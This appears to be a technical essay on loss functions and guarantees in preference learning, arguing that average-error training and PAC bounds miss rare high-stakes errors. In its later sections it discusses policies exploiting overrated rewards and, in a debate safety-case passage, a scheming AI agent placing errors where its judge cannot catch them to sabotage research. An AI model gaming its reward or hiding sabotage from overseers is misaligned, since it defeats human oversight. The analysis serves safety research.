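# Loss functions for preference learning when rare errors carry most of the stakes

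## What does preference learning minimise, and when do a few errors matter most?

Preference learning trains AI systems on judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one". Developers use it mainly on language models. After its first training, a language model only continues text, and preference learning is one of the later steps that teach it to answer questions in a way people like. Each training example is a preference comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the response that a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or, very often now, another AI model.

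Comparisons became popular because good behaviour is often easier to recognise than to specify. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and asked them to pick the better clip. Each comparison took three to five seconds. With between fifteen minutes and five hours of these comparisons, the system learned most of the tasks without access to the true score.

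Training on comparisons minimises the average loss over all of them. This is reasonable for many purposes, because a system that does well on average does well overall if no small group of cases matters much. Minimising the average is a problem when a few cases carry nearly all of the stakes, because each of them still counts only once.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. Developers usually make one by attaching a small output layer to a language model. Fitting it to the labels requires some assumption about how rewards give rise to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability P that a judge prefers the chosen response depend only on the gap d between the two rewards:

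d = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The second line is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives a little over 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. When judges rank more than two responses at once, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the Plackett-Luce model, which reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are two responses.

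The fitting itself is maximum likelihood. The log loss of a comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed label:

loss = −log P = log(1 + e^(−d))

Training minimises the mean of this loss over the dataset, so each of the n comparisons has weight 1/n. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) writes this mean as a sum over n pairs divided by n, and the sample code for a standard reward model in Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ends by calling a mean function.

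If a reward model gives the chosen response a 3 and the rejected response a 1, the gap is 2, P is 0.881, and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.127. If the model swaps those scores, it ranks the pair wrongly. The gap is then −2, P is 0.119, and the loss is 2.127. With 99 correct comparisons like the first and one mistake like the second, the average loss is 0.147, compared with 0.127 for a model with no mistakes. The mistake adds 0.02 whether the better response corrected a typo or a lethal drug dose. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same criticism of the labels, which record both a critical safety fix and a bit of polish as a single "win".

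Log loss also depends on the model's confidence, though, so it isn't quite a count of mistakes. A pair that the model misorders by a gap of 10 has a loss of about 10, while a pair that it narrowly misorders has a loss of about 0.7. Log loss therefore penalises confident mistakes heavily, whether or not they would do much harm, and developers sometimes weaken even that penalty. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, on the grounds that people slip at some constant rate however obvious the choice. Under that assumption P can never fall below 0.05, so the loss on any one comparison can never exceed about 3. This is sensible protection against bad labels, but it also limits how much any single comparison can influence the result, including one with a life at stake.

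When developers weight pairs unequally, the reason is usually statistical. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, used rankings of four to nine responses per prompt, and its developers scaled down the weight of the resulting pairs so that prompts with many responses would not dominate. Wang and colleagues reweight pairs to correct reward models' bias toward long and heavily formatted answers. Some annotation schemes record how strongly the judge preferred one response, but according to Lambert the most common practice is to discard that information and keep only which response was preferred.

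### Two ways to train on the comparisons

The system that produces responses is the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model and then train the policy to score well under it. The policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

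maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

where KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate. The reward term is another average, over prompts and over the policy's own responses.

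Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of that paper, skips the separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best policy. Write p for that policy and p₀ for the starting one. For a prompt x and response y,

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

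Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is expensive. But it depends only on the prompt, and the two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so it cancels out of the gap:

d = β log( p(chosen|x) / p₀(chosen|x) ) − β log( p(rejected|x) / p₀(rejected|x) )

DPO adjusts the policy directly by minimising the same log loss as above, with this d in place of the earlier one.

Lambert writes that DPO gives every pair equal weight, while Rafailov and colleagues stress that their update weights each pair. Both are right, because the weight in the update depends only on how the model currently orders the pair. The weight is β(1 − P), where 1 − P is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. A pair that the policy already orders correctly by a gap of 2 gets 0.12β, and a pair it has wrong by the same gap gets 0.88β. Training therefore concentrates on pairs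 that the model has not yet learned, but two equally misordered pairs get the same weight even if one error would be far more serious.

Both methods are in current use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, ends with RLHF against a publicly available reward model. RLHF comes last because a learned reward is easy to exploit, and running it late gives the policy less time to find responses that score well without being good. *Thomson* (2026) describes a pipeline with two DPO stages. After the first, the model had improved most in multilingual ability, reasoning and safety, but had become a little worse at coding and writing. Minimising an average loss permits this kind of trade, because gains in some areas can offset losses in others.

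### Error rate, cost and expected harm

For each of n cases, let e be 1 if the model judges the case wrongly and 0 otherwise. A reward model judges a comparison wrongly when it scores the rejected response above the chosen one. The error rate is the mean of e. Ranking accuracy, which reward-model benchmarks usually report, is one minus the error rate, ignoring ties.

Now give each case a cost c, the harm done if the model misjudges that case. Another word for it is the stakes of the case. Expected harm is the mean of c × e: add up the costs of the errors made, count correct cases as zero, and divide by n. There is a standard identity that connects the two quantities:

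expected harm = average cost × error rate + covariance(c, e)

If errors are equally likely in low-stakes and high-stakes cases, the covariance is zero, and halving the error rate halves the harm. Looking only at accuracy then loses nothing. The identity also shows that a few errors matter most when the stakes vary enormously and errors occur disproportionately in high-stakes cases, both of which are possible even when the error rate is low.

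Expected harm averages over all cases, so a reader worried about disasters may prefer conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction alpha of cases, such as the worst 1%.

### Heavy tails in the harm and in the reward

Discussions of rare disasters often use the term "heavy-tailed". Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the usual definition. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

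e^(tx) × Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

In practice, a single extreme value can outweigh all the others combined. The definition does not specify what X is, and in preference learning it could be either of two quantities that are easy to confuse.

One distribution is that of the harm errors cause. Most wrong answers waste somebody's time, a few lose somebody money, and a very few contribute to a death. This distribution depends on what people use the system for and doesn't change with the reward model's scores.

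Kwa and colleagues study error in the reward itself. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. They find that when X is heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model and staying very close to it in KL divergence. They also checked two open reward models. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the rewards from the larger one (Starling, 7 billion parameters) looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. The same model's results on 30,000 strings of random tokens were less clear. They take these results as a sign, though not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too.

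That is mildly reassuring about the reward, but it has no bearing on the harm that errors cause. If a reward model is never off by more than half a point, its errors have no heavy tail, but it can still misorder two answers to a question about drug doses when the answers' true values differ by 0.3. Conversely, a reward model could give an extremely high score to gibberish that would never hurt anyone who read it.

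### A running example

Suppose there are one million comparisons. For 999,900 routine ones, an error causes 1 unit of harm. For the other 100, which are critical, an error causes 100,000 units. Model A gets 2% of the routine comparisons wrong and none of the critical ones. Model B gets 1% of the routine comparisons wrong and half of the critical ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine errors | 19,998 | 9,999 |
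| Critical errors | 0 | 50 |
| All errors | 19,998 | 10,049 |
| Ranking accuracy | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Total harm | 19,998 | 5,009,999 |
| Expected harm per comparison | 0.02 | 5.01 |

B's 50 critical errors are half a percent of its errors and 99.8% of its harm.

Log loss is no better than accuracy at detecting this. Suppose both models separate every pair by a gap of 2, whether or not they order it correctly. The average log loss is then 0.167 for A and 0.147 for B, so B looks like the better fit. Greater confidence in the critical errors could in principle reverse that ranking, but B would have to misorder each of its 50 critical pairs by a gap of about 400 before its average rose to A's. With the 10% allowance for random answers, no gap would be large enough.

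The cost of 100,000 is made up, but the result does not depend much on it. The two models do equal harm when a critical error costs about 200, and A is safer at any higher cost. Below 200, B is better, and ranking the models by error rate is correct. The result depends far more on where the errors fall. If A also missed 2% of the critical comparisons and B missed 1% of them, total harm would be 219,998 for A and 109,999 for B, in proportion to their error rates. The example also simplifies real costs, which take more than two values. Its costs are not even heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because they have a maximum of 100,000 and a heavy-tailed quantity must be unbounded.

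The rarity of the critical cases is realistic enough. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warns that these figures could change materially as its methods improve. The estimates also count messages rather than comparisons, and a mediocre reply to many of these messages would do no harm, so they support the share of 100 in a million but not the harm of 100,000 assigned to an error.

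OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a milder real case of the same pattern. OpenAI gave ChatGPT short notes on earlier warning signs from a user's other conversations. On deliberately difficult tests, the default model's rate of safe responses rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. OpenAI ran this second test to check that the notes did not make ordinary conversations worse, so the result was reassuring. But a developer who collected comparisons only from everyday chats would have had no reason to choose the safer version.

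Model B makes about half as many errors as model A but does about 250 times as much harm. B still scores better on error rate, ranking accuracy and average log loss. Which loss, guarantee or test would rank A above B?

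## What does a low average error guarantee?

The standard guarantee in learning theory is an upper bound on the error rate. Ranking models by error rate cannot place model A above model B, because B makes fewer errors. The amount of harm the bound allows depends on how harm is distributed across errors, and it is easy to calculate.

### The PAC guarantee

The guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain the set-up using the example of someone who arrives on a Pacific island and wants to predict from colour and softness which papayas taste good. This person tastes a random sample and chooses a rule. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels another papaya drawn at random from the same distribution. In preference learning, the papayas correspond to comparisons and the rule to a reward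 model.

A learning method has a PAC guarantee if, with enough examples,

Pr(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, "approximately" means that the error is at most ε, and "probably" means that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample. An unrepresentative sample is always possible, and the guarantee then doesn't limit the error. The method must meet this standard for any distribution of cases, which is a strong requirement, but the definition weights each case by its frequency and ignores how serious an error on it would be. The guarantee also no longer applies when cases start to come from a different distribution, for instance because a policy trained against the reward model has begun to produce different responses.

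The amount of data needed has a short derivation in the simplest case. Suppose the learner chooses among N rules, one of which is perfect, and picks any rule that fits all m training examples. A rule with an error rate above ε fits them all with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most N such bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most N × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

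m = (1/ε) × log(N/δ)

In the university lecture *PAC Learning*, Khodak (2025) applies the formula to small decision trees that use two out of 100 yes-or-no features. There are 79,200 of these trees, and 318 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 5% with 99% confidence. For an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the formula gives about 159,000 examples.

People disagree in their preferences, so usually no available rule fits every label. The learner then has to compare the error rates of imperfect rules, and the data needed grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Khodak's bound for this case limits the gap between the true and training error rates to at most the square root of log(2N/δ)/(2m). Reducing that limit to 1 in 10,000 for the same small trees takes about 830 million examples. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues,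 2026) studies the intermediate case, where labels contain no randomness but no available rule is perfect. If any two rules disagree on only finitely many points, the data needed again grow roughly with 1/ε, though with a larger constant.

The proofs that learners cannot do better than these rates put the difficulty in rare cases. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) is mainly about quantum learners, but it also proves the classical limit. It uses one common case with probability 1 − 4ε and d rare cases that share the remaining 4ε. The common case is trivial to learn, but a learner with an error rate of ε can still get a quarter of the rare ones wrong. (Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) showed that a learner can match the classical limit when a perfect rule exists.) Ben-David and colleagues also put the hard part of their problem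 in a large set of points with little total probability, because a learner can memorise any point it has seen.

These are worst cases built for a proof, and rare cases are not necessarily high-stakes. Still, a learner that only just meets its average-error target may well make its errors on cases that rarely appeared in its training data. In the running example, 1 in 10,000 comparisons is critical, so a random training sample of 1,000 comparisons has a 90% chance of containing no critical ones.

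Khodak points out that the bounds behind these sample sizes guarantee nothing for modern deep networks, which can have millions of weights and still do well on an image dataset with fewer than 100,000 examples. In practice, developers measure the error rate on comparisons they held back from training. The rest of the argument needs only the error rate, however they obtained it.

### How much harm an error rate allows

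Suppose a model errs on a share ε of cases. Which errors would do the most harm? If the model gets some case wrong and a costlier one right, swapping the two increases the harm. So in the worst arrangement the model errs on the costliest share ε of cases and nowhere else. The average cost of a case in that group is the CVaR of the costs at level ε, which gives

expected harm ≤ ε × CVaR(costs, at level ε)

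This CVaR describes the distribution of costs before any model makes a judgment. The error rate and the costs alone cannot give a tighter bound, because a model reaches this one when its errors fall on the cases with the highest costs.

In the running example, a 1% error rate means 10,000 errors. In the worst case, these include all 100 critical comparisons and 9,900 routine ones, for a total harm of 10,009,900. Getting all million comparisons wrong would cause 10,999,900 in harm. A model that is right 99% of the time can therefore do 91% as much harm as one that is always wrong.

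| Error rate allowed | Errors | Largest possible harm | Share of all possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 10,099,900 | 91.8% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,009,900 | 91.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000,900 | 90.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10,000,000 | 90.9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1,000,000 | 9.1% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 100,000 | 0.9% |

Cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.01% lowers the ceiling by 1%. At the rates above, this takes about a thousand times as much data if a perfect rule exists, and a million times as much if none does. The guarantee rules out getting every critical comparison wrong only if it keeps errors below 1 in 10,000, and it rules out all critical errors only if it rules out errors of any kind.

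A and B look almost the same by this measure. A's error rate allows a harm of 10,019,898 and B's allows 10,009,949, although A's actual harm is 19,998.

The actual errors may be distributed very differently from this worst case. If all 10,000 errors were routine, the total harm would be 10,000, and if errors were unrelated to cost, it would be about 110,000. A 1% error rate is therefore compatible with total harm anywhere from 10,000 to 10 million, and narrowing that range requires information about where the errors fall.

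A developer who knows only that no error causes harm greater than C can still bound expected harm by ε × C. This bound is often very loose. In the running example, it treats every error as critical, so a 1% error rate gives a bound of 1,000 per comparison, when the true ceiling is 10.01.

Knowing the variance of the costs helps more, because it limits the covariance term in the identity for expected harm. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of an error indicator is √(ε(1 − ε)). Writing μ for the average cost and σ for its standard deviation,

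expected harm ≤ με + σ√(ε(1 − ε))

In the running example, μ is 11 and σ is almost exactly 1,000. At a 1% error rate, the bound is 99.6, about ten times too high. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the bound is 10.0, which is exactly right because the worst-case errors are then the critical comparisons.

The square root makes it hard to improve safety by improving accuracy. When the second term dominates, reducing the harm bound tenfold requires reducing errors a hundredfold. This takes a hundred times as much data if the data requirement scales as 1/ε, and ten thousand times as much if it scales as 1/ε².

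A low error rate guarantees even less when the harm from errors is so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite. Suppose the probability that an error on a random case would cause harm greater than x falls like x^(−a). If a is between 1 and 2, the average harm is finite but the variance is infinite, and the worst-case harm shrinks only like ε^(1 − 1/a). With a = 1.1, cutting the error rate tenfold reduces the worst case by 19%. If a is 1 or less, even the average harm is infinite, and no error rate above zero limits the expected harm.

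### When the average is enough

In the blog post *Low-Stakes Alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021), lead author of the 2017 experiments with robot and Atari clips, makes a serious case that average performance is all a developer needs when the stakes are low. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that only average behaviour over long periods counts. Those periods must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain.

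When each error does little harm, a developer does not need to foresee the difficult cases. The system handles some of them badly and learns from them in the next round of training. If the kind of case changes, errors rise temporarily until the system adapts, but they do little harm in total.

Christiano's formal version concerns a sequence of T decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can matter, assuming the system behaves well from then on, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before new data can affect the system. The benchmark is an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers want, of comparable ability. The goal is

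total regret = O(ρk√T)

where O(...) means "at most a constant times". Regret here is a sum of single-decision losses. Replace the benchmark's decisions by the actual system's decisions one at a time, and each replacement costs the difference in value between two outputs at that step. The differences add up to the total. If the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), ordinary gradient descent keeps the sum growing only as fast as √T. The regret per decision then shrinks towards zero as T grows.

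For a million decisions with ρ = 1, immediate retraining (k = 1), and a constant of 1, the bound on total regret is 1,000, or an average of 0.001 per decision. This is a much better guarantee than a fixed error rate, and it still holds when the distribution changes.

Christiano acknowledges gaps in the argument. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the bound becomes an educated guess. He argues that poor optimisation would hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, and that the sensible benchmark is the best model that training can find. The argument also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was, which nobody has. Low stakes per decision don't guarantee safety either, because a society could still deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

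Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to build such a setting in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. Training uses debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge's verdict determines the reward. If several open problems have solutions, this training keeps the share of wrong outputs below ε, and continuing it during use keeps the share there.

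Buhl and colleagues treat every error as having the worst possible result, much as in the ceiling above, because a scheming system could place its errors where the judge cannot catch them. The deployment is then acceptable if the agent cannot fit Z bad actions into one run, where Z is the fewest that could sabotage the research.

Even this calculation needs more than a low average error rate. Say a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The average run contains 10 errors. If errors are independent, a run with 50 of them practically never happens. But the average is also 10 if one run in five contains 50 errors and the others contain none. So the error rate has to stay low within each run, and Buhl and colleagues rely on the continued training to keep it there. They also list coordination between runs as a way the argument could fail.

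When the training signal itself is wrong in a share ε′ of cases, they give the regret bound as

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Dividing the second term by T gives ρε′, the crude bounded-cost limit from before. More training does not reduce it, because the training signal rewards those errors.

The premise that ρ is small fails when stakes are concentrated. In the running example ρ is 100,000, so even with immediate retraining and a perfect signal, the bound for a million decisions is 100 million, nine times the harm of getting every decision wrong. The bound is pessimistic because it treats every decision as critical, but it is no longer reassuring. Retraining is also much less useful when one error does most of the damage. It may protect the next person who asks about a drug dose, but the harm to the previous one may be irreversible.

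Buhl and colleagues say that their argument does not carry over to high-stakes settings. They hope that human judges make fewer mistakes when the consequences are more severe, so that the errors left after training are trivial. The covariance between cost and error would then be negative, and the trained system would resemble model A. Their hope is plausible for blatant dangers, which are easy to recognise, but less so for a subtly wrong dose. They offer no data either way.

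Christiano calls the other half of the problem "handling catastrophes". In the 2022 interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, of Redwood Research, told Filan that even a perfect training signal would leave this half unsolved, because a capable system might need only a few actions to do irrecoverable damage. His team wanted "as many nines as we can", meaning 99.9% reliability, then 99.99%, and so on. They trained a filter to stop a story generator from introducing injuries, then trained it further on examples built to fool it. The extra training made no measurable difference to its reliability on ordinary inputs. In the running example, the first four nines barely lower the upper bound on harm, so a team could make a lot of progress by this measure before ruling out anything important.

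### Bounding the error everywhere

One alternative is to bound the reward model's error on every response, instead of on average. If every learned reward is within η of the true one, any two responses that the model puts in the wrong order differ by at most 2η in true reward.

Suppose also that true reward is in units of harm, so that critical pairs in the running example differ by 100,000 and routine pairs by 1. With η = 50, the model orders every critical pair correctly but could still get every routine pair wrong, for a total harm of 999,900. That model would have 0.01% accuracy but do about a tenth of the harm that a 1% error rate allows. This protection for critical pairs requires the reward to be on the scale of the stakes.

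Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove a bound of this uniform kind. They consider an observer who watches someone make choices while that person is still learning what is good, and who tries to infer the underlying rewards. The data are observed choices instead of labelled comparisons, but the link from reward to choice is a close relative of Bradley-Terry: the learner picks an option with probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is its current estimate of the reward and β measures how reliably it picks the better option. The observer works backwards from how often the learner picks each option. For a single repeated choice, their result amounts to

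largest reward error ≤ (2/βκ) × (sampling error + effect of the learner's own mistakes)

Here κ is the smaller of the least likely option's observed frequency and its frequency once the learner knows the true rewards. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.

Dividing by κ is a problem for terrible options, which matter most, because the more reliably people avoid an option, the less their choices reveal about how bad it is. Under this choice rule, people choose an option whose reward is g below the best with probability at most e^(−βg). With β = 1 and a gap of 10, that is less than 1 in 22,000. The observer then needs about five million times as many observations to get the same sampling term as when κ is 1 in 10.

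The bound also requires that the learner follow the exponential choice rule, that its estimates converge to the truth, and that the observer know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a weaker and more natural assumption, that the learner's average regret vanishes over time, is not enough. A learner who always takes the first option might be indifferent between all of them or might have found the only one worth having, so the observer can identify a best option but cannot bound the error in the estimated rewards.

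The guarantee weakens further when choices take place in many different situations. The paper weights the error in each situation by the square root of the share of time the learner has spent there. A situation that comes up once in 10,000 steps gets a weight of 0.01, and a situation where the learner has not yet tried every option does not count at all. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the weighting fair because there are fewer data about rare situations. It is a fair way to assess the observer, but for someone worried about rare and costly situations, it again discounts the errors that a uniform guarantee was supposed to count fully.

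### Guarantees over many requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a different approach called Aligned-PAC learning. In their motivating example, a driving version of models A and B, a self-driving system learns to imitate human drivers. If its predictions improve slightly on ordinary wide roads, its average loss can fall even if it now has a 50% chance of hitting a rare hazard.

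Their remedy is to replace the single objective by a population of requirements. Each requirement has its own loss function, its own distribution of cases and a threshold for acceptable average loss. The aim is to minimise the probability that a randomly drawn requirement fails:

Pr(average loss on the requirement > its threshold)

A model gets no credit for beating a threshold by a wide margin, so better lane-keeping cannot make up for collisions. Suppose the running example allows at most 3% errors on routine comparisons and at most 1% on critical ones. Model A meets both requirements. Model B meets the routine one but gets 50% of critical comparisons wrong, so A ranks above B under this guarantee.

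Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also show how to check a finished model. A developer draws requirements at random, tests the model on fresh cases from each, and accepts it only if it passes all of them. To be 99% confident that no more than 5% of requirements are violated by more than 0.05, the developer needs 185 requirements with 139 cases each, or 25,715 cases in total. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it avoids the problem that makes classical PAC bounds useless for deep networks.

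A certificate that at most 5% of requirements fail still has the same weakness as the error rate, because the failures could be the most important 5%. If 1 requirement in 100 concerns critical comparisons, the model can fail it and still satisfy the certificate. The margin also matters, because adding 0.05 to a 1% threshold allows 6 critical errors out of 100, which would do 30 times as much harm as model A does in total. A developer can give critical requirements more weight and tighter margins, but must first know which requirements are critical.

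A stronger result holds for requirements that the developer has already written down. Training starts with equal weights on all the requirements. Each round trains a model, tests it on fresh cases from every requirement, and raises the weights of the requirements with the worst results relative to their thresholds. After enough rounds, a random mixture of the trained models satisfies every requirement with high probability. The guarantee applies to each requirement separately, but only on average over that requirement's cases, and individual models in the mixture may fail some requirements.

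This result assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1, that a single model could meet almost every requirement with some margin, and that training reliably finds a nearly optimal model for any set of weights. With 100 requirements, 99% confidence and a slack of 0.1 left after allowing for imperfect training, the theorem requires about 29,500 rounds, each of which trains a model. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua report no experiments.

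They do not settle when success on the training requirements extends to requirements the model has never encountered. They suggest that an AI system could propose new requirements and look for missing ones by studying a model's failures, but warn that it might share the model's blind spots. If neither the developer nor the AI system thought of a critical case, it would be absent from the population of requirements, and no certificate based on that population would cover it.

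## What happens to rare errors when a policy is optimised against the learned reward?

A reward model's error rate is an average over the responses that developers collected. Training a policy against the reward model makes high-scoring responses more common, and a response can score well either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. An error that was rare in the training comparisons can therefore become common in the policy's output.

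Optimising against the learned reward can make rare errors common. The optimal policy under RLHF multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the learned reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty, and then rescales. If two responses are equally good but the reward model overrates one by 1 point, then with β = 0.1 training raises the overrated one's probability relative to the other by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Suppose the starting model produces such an overrated response once in 10,000 tries, and all other responses get the same, correct score. After training, 69% of the policy's responses are overrated, even though the reward model is still wrong on only 1 in 10,000 of the starting model's responses.

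Best-of-N sampling is a gentler way of using a reward model: it draws N responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. If the overrated response again has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being drawn, it is selected about 10% of the time with N = 1,024, still a thousandfold increase. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) tested best-of-N on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with checkable answers, raising N from 1 to 1,024. Accuracy rose at first, then typically fell as N grew further, although the reward model's scores kept rising. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part, and gives a small example in which RLHF makes responses worse even though the reward predicted quality well in the training data.

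The dangerous errors are those that score a bad response above all the alternatives. Some other errors are harmless, such as scoring a terrible response as merely bad, because the policy avoids that response anyway.

### Coverage

Learning theory deals with this problem by adding a coverage term to the bound on regret. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, give a version that is easy to derive. Let s be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the starting policy's responses, after subtracting the average error for each prompt (a constant added to every response changes no decision). An error of size E on a response with starting probability q adds only about qE² to the mean square. So the error on that one response can be as large as

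s × √(1/q − 1)

With s = 0.01, the largest possible error is 0.01 for a response that the starting policy gives half the time, 1 for a response it gives once in 10,000 times, and 10,000 for a response it gives once in a trillion times.

The regret bound follows almost at once. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response can go wrong by overrating its choice, by underrating the best response, or both, so

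regret ≤ 2s × √(C − 1)

where C is the average of 1/q over prompts. This greedy policy might choose any response that some candidate reward model would rank first, so C has to use the smallest q among all of those. If s² shrinks like 1/n, where n is the amount of data, a C that is 10,000 times larger takes about 10,000 times as much data to offset.

Lee and colleagues analyse squared error on numerical rewards and leave the Bradley-Terry log loss to future work. Zhu and colleagues had already proved a bound for log loss in a simpler setting, where the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the response. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a small correction for features that the data do not cover, a cautious policy achieves

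regret ≤ constant × K × √((d + log(1/δ))/n) × coverage term

The coverage term is large when the best policy's responses depend on features that rarely differed within the compared pairs. If such a feature differed in 1 comparison in 10,000, the term is about 100. This has the same effect on the bound as discarding the other 9,999 comparisons in every 10,000, which contain no information about that feature.

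K is a separate difficulty because it grows roughly exponentially with M, the largest reward that the model class allows. It equals 2 + e^M + e^(−M), which is about 5 when M is 1 and about 22,000 when M is 10. Judges almost always agree when the gap between two responses is large, so it is hard to infer the size of the gap from their labels. Critical pairs in the running example differ by 100,000 units of harm. Rewards on that scale would need an M of at least 50,000, and the bound would then be too large to be useful for any dataset anyone could collect.

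### Choosing by a lower estimate

The cautious policy in that theorem comes from pessimism, which means choosing by a lower estimate of reward instead of the best estimate. Zhu and colleagues first fit the reward model as usual. They then consider every set of weights statistically compatible with the data, score each policy by the weights that give it the lowest reward, and choose the policy with the highest score.

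Suppose the learned reward is 5 for one response, give or take 0.5, and 8 for another, give or take 6. The greedy policy picks the second response. The pessimistic policy compares the lower ends of the two ranges, 4.5 and 2, and picks the first. It loses 3 points if both estimates are right, but avoids losing 3 if the first response is worth 5 and the second is really worth only 2.

Pessimism can matter even with unlimited data. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which the greedy policy's expected regret never falls below 0.1 as the number of comparisons n grows, while the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks like 1/√n. More comparisons between well-covered responses don't correct an overestimate of a response that the data barely cover. Log loss makes such overestimates likely. If a response appears in one comparison and wins it, the loss keeps falling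 as its reward rises, so the best fit gives it the highest reward the model allows.

Pessimism also improves the coverage term C in Lee and colleagues' bound, which then depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, rather than every response that might look best by mistake. But the guarantee is weak if the data cover the best policy poorly. The reward estimate for a safe answer to a rare and dangerous question may be as uncertain as the estimate for a bad one, so a pessimistic policy may avoid both. Pessimism also protects only against errors caused by too little data. If judges consistently prefer answers that confidently give the wrong dose to answers that cautiously give the right one, more labels make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer, and its lower estimate of that answer's reward rises along with its best estimate.

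Exact pessimism is impractical for large neural networks. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang et al., 2025) approximates it by training the reward model a second time. In each round, best-of-N sampling finds responses that the current reward model scores highly. An update then lowers the scores of those responses relative to ordinary ones, while a log-loss term keeps the model consistent with the original comparisons.

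They tested this on summarising text with a language model of about a billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each summary beat a human one. The starting policy won 25.6% of the time. The win rates after reinforcement learning were as follows, with the KL divergence from the starting policy in brackets.

| | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
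| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model left the policy far worse than before training. The pessimistic reward model prevented this, but its best result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary model's, so on this task pessimism mostly replaced the KL penalty, with little improvement. The gain was larger on a task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3% and ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty scored 91.8%. All of these figures are averages, so a policy that gave a disastrous response once in 10,000 times would have scored about the same.

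A selection rule can also be too pessimistic. Hsu and colleagues found that a pessimistic rule avoided the late decline in accuracy seen with best-of-N, but its accuracy stopped improving early.

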